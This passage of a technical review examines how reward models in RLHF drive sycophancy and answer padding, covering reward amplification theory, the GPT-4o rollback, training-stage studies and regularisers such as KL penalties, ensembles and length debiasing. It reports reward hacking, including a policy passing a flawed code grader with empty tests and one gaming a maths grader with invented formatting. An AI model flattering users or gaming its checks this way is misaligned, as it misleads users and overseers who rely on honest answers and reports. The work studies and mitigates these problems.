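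Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The corrections gave no explanation, so a bias towards detail or length could account for much of this result. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

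Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced agreement with users' suggested answers and repetition of their misattributions of poems. During reinforcement learning, repetition of misattributions increased, as did biased feedback on users' work, though both were already present at the start.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Whether a given reward raises or lowers sycophancy depends on which replies it ranks highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into an exact condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy weights each reply by exp(r/β), so its rate of agreement is the reference policy's average of A · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference policy's own rate gives

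change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference policy's replies. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) Since A is either 0 or 1, the same expression becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average over its other replies. Agreement rises when m₁ > m₀ and falls when m₁ < m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%, so reward training cannot increase agreement with a false belief that the reference policy never endorses.

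When optimisation is weak (large β), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition simplifies to whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong optimisation is less predictable, because a few very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. For example, if every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3, agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If the reference policy agrees half of the time, the optimal policy agrees 58% of the time at β = 1 but only 26% at β = 0.5. A few very high-scoring flattering replies, in place of the excellent corrections, would have the opposite effect. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore be wrong about whether heavy tuning increases or reduces agreement.

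Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly. It changes agreement by N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where A is a reply's agreement and U is the fraction of the reference policy's replies that score no higher than that reply. As N grows, the change comes to depend only on the highest-scoring replies.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers perfectly, the mean reward for agreeing replies minus the mean reward for corrections equals the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over pairs of an agreeing reply and a correction. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough to make this average positive. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. Labellers choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing replies have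 the lower mean reward.

Real preferences don't fit the model perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of this mismatch. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, agreement is guaranteed to have the higher mean reward only when the average log-odds in its favour exceeds 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. That corresponds to agreement being preferred about 55.5% of the time, which is close to the largest effects in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. For much smaller biases, the theorem therefore can't determine whether agreement has the higher mean reward.

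Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the second cause is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, and their large preference for answers that agree with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in many other ways.

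Researchers tested this with SycophancyEval questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer or challenges an earlier one. A language model wrote 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections to each prompt, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing replies had a higher mean score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling selected agreeing replies more often on those prompts and less often on the others. A policy agreed more often after PPO tuning than before.

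The split by prompt is a fairly weak test, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the replies. It isn't circular, though, because the replies used for sorting came from a different language model. A more serious concern, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two sets of replies may differ in tone and style as well as agreement, because one was written under a system prompt to support the user and the other under a system prompt to be accurate. The reward models were also small, from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They scored the correction higher on most prompts, so these results support amplification on a substantial minority of prompts, not a general rule that RLHF makes models sycophantic.

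### The GPT-4o rollback

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which a change in rewards apparently made a deployed model sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

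OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

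Adding a user-feedback reward could make training encourage agreement with false claims even if the main reward has no fault. Suppose the main reward scores agreement 0.10 points lower than correction, and the user-feedback reward scores it 0.20 points higher. If the rewards are weighted 80% and 20%, agreement scores 0.04 points lower overall, so training still discourages it. At 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.02 points higher, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

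OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The accounts therefore make it plausible that the new reward contributed, but don't show how much. According to them, the release went ahead because offline tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. If the trial users liked the flattery for the same reason that users gave it a thumbs-up, the trial could not have revealed that the reward favoured sycophancy.

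### Sycophancy before reward training

Comparing a model before and after one update can't show how sycophantic it was to begin with. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users and accepting their framing.

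| Test and model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
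| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Every model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase came from fine-tuning on example answers.

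The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so it had 92% of the later score beforehand, but only 83% if scores are measured from the neutral point of 50%. OLMo 3 gained another 11.7 points in its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but this came after preference training and so isn't part of its effect. Still, these details don't support the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models.

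Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. On average, example answers and preference data activated it to a similar degree in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to sycophancy is greatest during fine-tuning on examples.

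This comparison is less convincing than the benchmark scores. Preference training uses the difference between preferred and rejected replies, so the average over both is weak evidence of what it teaches. Preferred replies activated the direction more strongly than rejected ones in all three families, as the older explanation would predict. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many warm words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track tone.

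The study has two larger gaps as evidence about reward models. Its preference stages used DPO or a related method, with no separate reward model, so it doesn't test the reward-model pipeline that Shapira and colleagues analyse. Also, some of the example answers came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that the models in the study learned from examples could come from that earlier training.

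### How far a claim moves the model

In the SycEval results, the pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions, but this does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning made them less sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why such rates can mislead. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the option the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

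For example, a pretrained model might give its own answer a probability of 50% and the user's option 20%, a lead of 0.92 in natural log probability. If the user's opinion shifts that gap by 1.5 towards the user's option, the model changes its answer. After tuning, the same model might give the two options 97% and 1%, a lead of 4.57. A shift of 3 would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the user's opinion moved the model twice as far. A benchmark that counts changed answers would rate the tuned model as more robust.

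Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. They then compared the push from different sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is usually wrong. Every pretrained model already responded to such claims, and later training largely preserved its ranking of them. With ten comparisons per model and dataset, the direction was the same before and after in 196 of 200 cases. Not all of this push is deference, since merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced at least half as much as a professor's endorsement.

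The result was different in conversation, where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed its answer more often than its pretrained ancestor at the same lead. Most released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative, released models from three of the families switched almost regardless of how firmly they had held the original answer.

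So Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes models defer to claims in a prompt, and that later training makes them give in to objections. The second finding seems to conflict with the SycEval scores, in which pretrained models gave in most. But SycEval's objections escalate to arguments and citations, and a language model grades the free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, took a single letter as the model's answer, and compared answers with equal leads. A model whose answer has a small lead may well change it after a citation but not after a plain "Are you sure?".

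The two studies agree more about preference training than their titles suggest. In both, Tülu 3 gave in less often after DPO than after fine-tuning on examples, while OLMo gave in more often, although one study used OLMo 2 and the other OLMo 3. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the data and recipe, which also fits Shapira and colleagues' condition. Yao and colleagues' multiple-choice method can't show whether the same holds for long answers or for models that reason before replying.

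### What a correction to the reward can reach

The cleanest way to test a reward's effect is to change the reward and keep everything else fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, using a language-model judge instead of a trained reward model. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each one, they trained one policy with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite.

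After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of judges, 36.9% with the second, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. It was higher with the first set in all 20 pairs, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points. The reward clearly had a causal effect, and longer training might have increased it. But most of the inappropriate agreement remained even with judges that discouraged these values. Of twenty randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause the problem.

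Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A reward correction would affect this increase only if the tuning prompts included such profiles or the policy generalised to them.

In Tülu 3, preference training raised agreement on opinion questions from 84.8% to 92.0%, so a reward that favoured neither agreement nor disagreement would leave the rate at 84.8%. To reach 50%, the reward would have to favour disagreement, by 0.17 points in the simple model with β = 0.1 and by 0.34 with β = 0.2. The required difference grows with β because a stronger KL penalty holds the policy closer to the reference policy, which already agrees too much. For questions of fact, a penalty on agreement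 also has to distinguish false claims from true ones, or it will teach the policy to contradict users who are right.

An experiment on a reward correction should therefore measure the reference policy as well as the policies tuned with the original and corrected rewards. If sycophancy is 60% in the reference policy, 71% after tuning with the original reward and 60% after tuning with the corrected one, the correction has removed all of the increase. If the reference policy was already at 71%, the corrected reward has lowered sycophancy below its starting level, which risks overcorrection. Tests that count changed answers should also compare answers with equal leads, since a policy can score better just by becoming more certain.

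## Can constraints that name no particular bias reduce length and agreement?

A developer who does not know which biases a reward model has can still restrict training in general ways, for example by limiting how far the policy drifts from the reference policy or how much an extreme score counts. These restrictions help only if reward hacking leads the policy to write unusual replies. Overlong replies are sometimes unusual, but sycophantic ones often are not, because the reference policy may already write many replies that agree with a mistaken user.

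### How much drift to allow

Using a KL penalty assumes that the reward model is most reliable close to the reference policy. The overoptimisation curves from Gao and colleagues show how much a well-chosen limit on drift could help. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score follows d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is a gold score of 1 at a divergence of 4 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms), which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, the divergence reaches 9 nats and the gold score falls to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

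A developer cannot find this peak from the reward model's score, because a and b describe the true reward. But Gao and colleagues found that the policy's size had little effect on where the peak occurred. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when tuned on the same reward model.

Aouad and colleagues relate the useful amount of drift to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the gain in true reward is at most

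s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 7.6 nats, and a million justify 9.9. Any drift beyond that brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation.

This analysis assumes labelling errors are random, so it doesn't show how much of the permitted drift will be towards a consistent bias.

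Direct evidence on length is mixed. In PPO experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty reversed part of the increase in length. However, DPO policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction aimed at length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

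### When the KL penalty blocks useful change

An experiment from October 2026 shows both the strength and the drawback of a KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on medium and hard programming problems. The flawed grader accepted any test function the model wrote for itself that ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution.

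They evaluated each policy under four system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. The table gives averages over the four.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The KL penalty eliminated the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the starting model's under every system prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. Accuracy after training without a penalty had standard deviations of 2.4 to 6.3 points, so the size of the gain that the penalty prevented is uncertain.

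Their alternative also uses KL divergence but measures it in a different place. The policy earns rewards under a system prompt that describes it as a programmer, while the penalty applies to its answers with no added system prompt:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + w · KL(π ‖ π_ref), measured without the system prompt.

This leaves the policy freer to change under the training prompt. Hacking still disappeared under that prompt too, perhaps because the penalty made the exploit rarer during training, so the policy had fewer chances to learn that the exploit earned reward.

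The experiment measured neither answer length nor sycophancy. The exploit was also an unusually favourable test for both penalties, because the starting model never used it. A penalty that preserves a model's default behaviour would also preserve its sycophancy.

### Staying where the reward model has data

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model may be accurate over a wider or differently shaped region. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the preference data to define that region. They train a network to predict the next token in those data and call an answer unsupported if it contains a token that the data would not support at that point. When they compared tuned answers with the initial model's answers, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs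 with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

Their method changes the estimate of future reward that guides reinforcement learning. It gives tokens outside the supported set the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their usual estimates once the policy uses only those tokens. This steers the policy away from strange symbols or phrasing without penalising every departure from the reference policy.

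Padded and flattering answers can both pass such a filter. Preference datasets contain many long answers and many replies that begin by agreeing, so these answers may use only supported tokens. The reward model's error on them comes from the labels rather than from a lack of data. The filter would help more with answers much longer than any in the training set, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

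### Why an ensemble can share a bias

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and uses their disagreement as a warning. Two common ways to combine the scores are

r' = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_k) and r' = min(r₁, …, r_k).

Both methods penalise an answer that some ensemble members score much lower than others. This protects against errors that differ between members, such as one model giving high scores to an odd phrase.

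Suppose each ensemble member's score is the sum of the true reward, a shared bias and an independent error. Averaging k members divides the variance of the independent error by k but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If all five members of an ensemble score agreement 0.05 points too high, the mean and the minimum both rise by 0.05, but the variance between members stays the same and so can't be used to detect the bias.

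Members can also share a bias while disagreeing about its size. If five reward models add 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003 points per token, then 100 extra tokens raise the mean by 0.2 points. The variance across members is 0.004, so with λ = 1 the variance penalty reduces the gain to 0.196. Taking the minimum instead reduces the gain to 0.1, which still rewards padding.

Ensembles are more promising when the training data don't determine how length should affect the score. If better answers in the training pairs are always longer, one member might learn to reward quality and another to reward length. They would give a long, poor answer different scores, and the minimum would be the score from the member that learned quality. But members with similar training may all learn the feature that is easiest to detect. Dai and colleagues raise this concern, citing 2023 work by Eisenstein and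 colleagues, and note that members can make the same errors on unfamiliar answers.

### Preserving or compressing what the reward model represents

Training a reward model also changes the language model it is built on. The final layer computes the reward from a list of numbers called the hidden state, and any change to the hidden state that helps separate preferred answers from rejected ones lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. These changes may erase general knowledge about text that would help the network judge unfamiliar answers.

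GRM, a method from 2024, counters this by keeping the network's ability to write text. In simplified form, its loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss.

The text-generation loss encourages hidden states that are useful for both predicting and scoring text. This could make the reward model generalise better, but the added term contains no information about whether to reward length or agreement. A network needs to represent both features to write text well. Dai and colleagues used this kind of hidden-state regularisation in their reward models, so it does not by itself prevent the errors on unsupported answers described above.

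InfoRM, also from 2024, compresses the hidden state instead of preserving it. It passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a small random code z, and charges for the information that z carries:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + α · KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ q₀(z)).

Here q is the distribution of codes for a given answer and q₀ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the answer. Encoding a feature that does little to predict the labels should raise the penalty more than it reduces the prediction error, so the reward model should discard it.

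Spurious features are a problem because they predict the labels. In the earlier experiment where 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones opened with "Yes, you are right", that opening alone would reduce the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.69 to 0.50 per pair. Recording whether a reply has the opening takes little information, at most 0.69 nats. Judging whether a medical explanation is correct takes much more, so a tight bottleneck could discard information about correctness before information about agreement.

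InfoRM's 2025 successor adds a constraint on the policy. It measures how far an answer's code lies from the codes of the reference policy's answers, allowing for their normal spread, and penalises outliers. This could penalise an answer several times the usual length, but it may miss a polite endorsement of a false belief if the reference policy often writes similar replies.

### Making the rewards sum to zero

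The clearest measured effect on length comes from batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that the Bradley-Terry loss makes some hidden states excessively large, which produces extreme and unreliable rewards. Their loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (mean reward in the batch)².

Suppose a batch has two pairs, with the winner scoring 4 and the loser 1 in the first, and the winner scoring 2 and the loser −1 in the second. The mean of the four rewards is 1.5, so the added term is λ × 1.5², or 2.25λ. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward gives 2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, which brings the term to zero. Both winners still lead by 3 points, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

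For a batch of n rewards, the derivative of this term with respect to each reward is 2 × mean / n, so the term pushes every reward equally in the same direction. In the example, the derivative is 0.75 for all four answers, including the one at −1, which the term pushes further from zero. Rewards of 10, −10, 10 and −10 incur no penalty because their mean is zero. Hong and colleagues give a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward, which would pull hardest on outliers, but that does not follow from the formula.

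Over many random batches, the term also discourages differences in average score between prompts, because a batch that happens to contain several high-scoring prompts has a positive mean. But those differences do not affect tuning. The term does not directly limit the gap between a long and a short answer to the same prompt, and can affect that gap only through parameters that the network uses for all its scores.

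The measured effects are still substantial. Hong and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested several values of λ on RM-Bench. A preference for rich style raises a model's score on the benchmark's easy split and lowers it on the hard split.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
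| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

As λ rises, accuracy improves on the hard split and falls on the easy one, while overall accuracy barely changes. The reward model favours rich style less, but it is no better at recognising correct answers when styles match. The λ = 0 model had already been released by another team, so other differences in training may affect that comparison, but the trend also appears among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained.

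They then used the model with λ = 0.001 to tune a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Policy | Mean AlpacaEval length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward tuning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Tuned with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Tuned with the sum-to-zero reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

With the regularised reward model, the policy gave answers about 40% shorter than those of the other two policies. Hong and colleagues report a 7% improvement in win rate, but this figure is relative. The absolute gain over the standard reward model is 0.61 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of each win rate (roughly one point with 805 prompts), so the result is consistent with no change in quality.

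The standard reward model had not made answers longer, so the regulariser made the policy more concise than it was before tuning. That is useful if the original answers were padded and harmful if they weren't. The length-controlled win rate is weak evidence of whether the shorter answers were better, since it can rate short answers far higher than human judges do. None of these tests measures sycophancy.

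### Limiting what an extreme score can earn

Bounded reward shaping leaves the reward model alone and transforms its output. The version that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025 is, for a single reference answer,

r' = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy to the same prompt. The new reward always lies between 0 and 1. It rises quickly while the answer is close to the reference in score, then levels off, so a policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher.

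If the original reward rises by 0.002 per token, an extra token adds 0.0005 to the shaped reward when the answer scores near the reference, but only 0.000035 when it scores 4 points above. Shaping would therefore leave little reward for padding an answer that already scores far above the reference, but it would also shrink the reward for making that answer more accurate or clearer.

The transformation preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-N sampling, and a reply that scores slightly higher because it agrees with the user still does. If agreement raises a reply's score by 0.05 points near the reference score, the transformation reduces that advantage to about 0.0125. It also shrinks all other score differences near the reference by a factor of four, so a developer who divides β by four to restore the original strength of training also restores the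 incentive to agree.

When scores differ more, shaping can raise or lower sycophancy. In the earlier example where every agreeing reply scored 1 and a few excellent corrections scored 3, tuning with β = 0.5 reduced agreement from 50% to 26%. With r_ref = 0 and β = 0.125, which keeps the same strength near the reference score, the shaped reward instead raises agreement to 69%, because shaping removes most of the extra credit for an excellent correction.

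If the rare high scores belong to agreeing replies, the result reverses. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and 5% score 3. The original reward raises agreement from 50% to 74%, and the shaped reward lowers it to 31%. Bounding rewards therefore works well against sycophancy when a few extreme scores cause it, but it does little about a small, widespread preference for agreement.

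### Searching for flat optima

Gradient regularisation restricts the policy's training without a reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²,

where the gradient describes how the average reward changes with the policy's parameters. The penalty favours flat optima, at which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward.

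A flat optimum in the parameters implies, under some assumptions, that similar answers receive similar rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the reward model's score must be an error. Avoiding sharp peaks therefore keeps the policy where the reward model is more accurate. The proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, so the case for using this method on language models is mainly empirical.

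The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. This makes each update slower. In one setting, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but the total time rose little because writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the method against a KL penalty and against reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. The figures are win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

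| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward tuning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regulariser | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three runs when the whole process was repeated for the 1.5B policy. Reference resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

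Ackermann and colleagues did not report answer length or sycophancy as outcomes. They used the same language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to label preferences and to judge the final answers, so any bias it had towards length or agreement would have affected both training and evaluation. They also limited answers to 106 tokens during training, which left little room for excess length.

Gradient regularisation worked best against a more obvious kind of hacking. When a small language model graded maths answers, an unregularised policy learned to get undeserved reward by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Without regularisation, a 1.5B policy ended at 1.9% accuracy, compared with 55.5% under a KL penalty and 67.8% under gradient regularisation. Exploits like these can depend on exact formatting, so a slightly different answer may lose the reward.

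A steady reward of 0.002 per token has no such peak, because each added sentence changes the score by a similar small amount. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this.

Sycophancy raises a different problem because similar sentences, such as "Yes, antibiotics will help" and "No, antibiotics won't help", can have very different true rewards. A reward model should score these two far apart. The assumption that similar answers deserve similar rewards therefore fits tone and formatting better than it fits correcting a false belief.

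Resetting the reference policy after each round can make this worse. Five rounds produce the same optimal policy as a fixed reference policy with one-fifth of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, where one round of tuning raised agreement from 60% to 71%, five rounds raise it to 95% unless the developer increases β.

### How little the policy must change to agree more

A KL limit is effective against a behaviour only if reaching that behaviour requires a large divergence. When a policy raises the frequency of some behaviour from p to q and changes nothing else, the divergence is

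q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the earlier example, answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. Moving the mean by Δ tokens then requires a divergence of at least Δ² / (2 × 50²).

| Change on the affected prompts | Smallest KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim rises from 60% to 71% | 0.03 nats |
| Agreement with a false claim rises from 60% to 95% | 0.33 nats |
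| Agreement with a false claim rises from 1% to 95% | 4.2 nats |
| Mean length rises from 200 to 250 tokens | 0.5 nats |
| Mean length rises from 200 to 400 tokens | 8 nats |
| An exploit rises from one answer in a million to half of them | 6.2 nats |

A limit of one nat would rule out the exploit and keep the mean length below about 271 tokens. But it would still allow agreement to rise from 60% to 100%, which takes only 0.51 nats. If users make false claims in 5% of prompts, that change adds less than 0.03 nats to the average over all prompts, so a developer who tracks only the average divergence would probably not notice it. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

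Best-of-4 sampling has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Even so, it raises agreement from 60% to 97% if the reward model scores every agreeing reply above every correction.

General constraints are therefore best suited to preventing large increases in length, which take the policy far from the reference and may take the reward model beyond its training data. A moderate increase needs little drift and no extreme scores, so preventing it usually requires a method that targets length explicitly. For sycophancy, the reference policy's own rate of agreement with false claims matters most. If that rate is only 1%, a KL limit can keep the tuned policy close to it. If it is already 60%, a limit strict enough to prevent any increase would also block most of what reward tuning is meant to teach.

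## How can a reward model be trained to ignore length?

Most methods for training a reward model to ignore length penalise some dependence between reward and length, but they differ in how much they forbid. The mildest penalties rule out only a straight-line trend. The strictest standard requires that an answer would keep its score if only its length changed. Stricter methods leave a policy fewer ways to earn reward by padding, but they can also remove more of the reward for qualities that legitimately go with length, such as a fuller explanation.

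### A small network to absorb the bias

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains a main reward model with 7 billion parameters together with a smaller one with 560 million, then discards the smaller one. The smaller model has a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. Random noise added to its inputs disrupts the meaning of an answer without changing the number of tokens.

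The two models form a product of experts, which means that training multiplies their probabilities for each answer and rescales the result. For a preference pair, this is the same as adding their score gaps:

P(winner beats loser) = σ(gap_main + gap_small).

Suppose the small model scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the main model scores both answers equally. Together they give the longer answer an 88% chance of winning. If it did win, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score gap has size 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the shorter answer won, the size is 0.88. The main model therefore learns about seven times as much from pairs in which the shorter answer won, which are evidence against rewarding length.

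With an Alpaca policy (a fine-tuned version of Llama) and Anthropic's HH data, answers averaged 513 characters before PPO, 689 after PPO with a standard reward model and 586 after PPO with the main expert. On a second dataset, the figures were 532, 721 and 617. The method prevented slightly more than half of the increase on both datasets. Human judges preferred its answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though Shen and colleagues collected only a limited number of judgements.

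The loss has no term for length, so the small model can learn any simple pattern, including useful ones. It did learn to favour length here, since a policy tuned on the small model alone wrote 684 characters on the HH data. But the main model kept some of the bias. The correlation between its reward and length fell from 0.18 to 0.15 in the Alpaca version, and from 0.39 to 0.30 in a version built on another language model.

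### Two heads and a penalty on correlation

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, measure length directly. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, that read the same hidden state. One produces a quality reward r_Q and the other a length reward r_L. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ(r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) − r_Q(y_l) − r_L(y_l)).

By itself, this loss would let the network divide the reward between the heads in any way. A length loss separates them:

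length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward has no linear correlation with length and the length reward has a perfect one. An orthogonality loss, |w_Q · w_L|, also pushes the weights of the two heads towards different directions in the hidden state. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy both penalties and destroy the quality reward, so ODIN fixes the size of each head's weights. The full loss is

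ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss for winners + length loss for losers) + λ_O · orthogonality loss.

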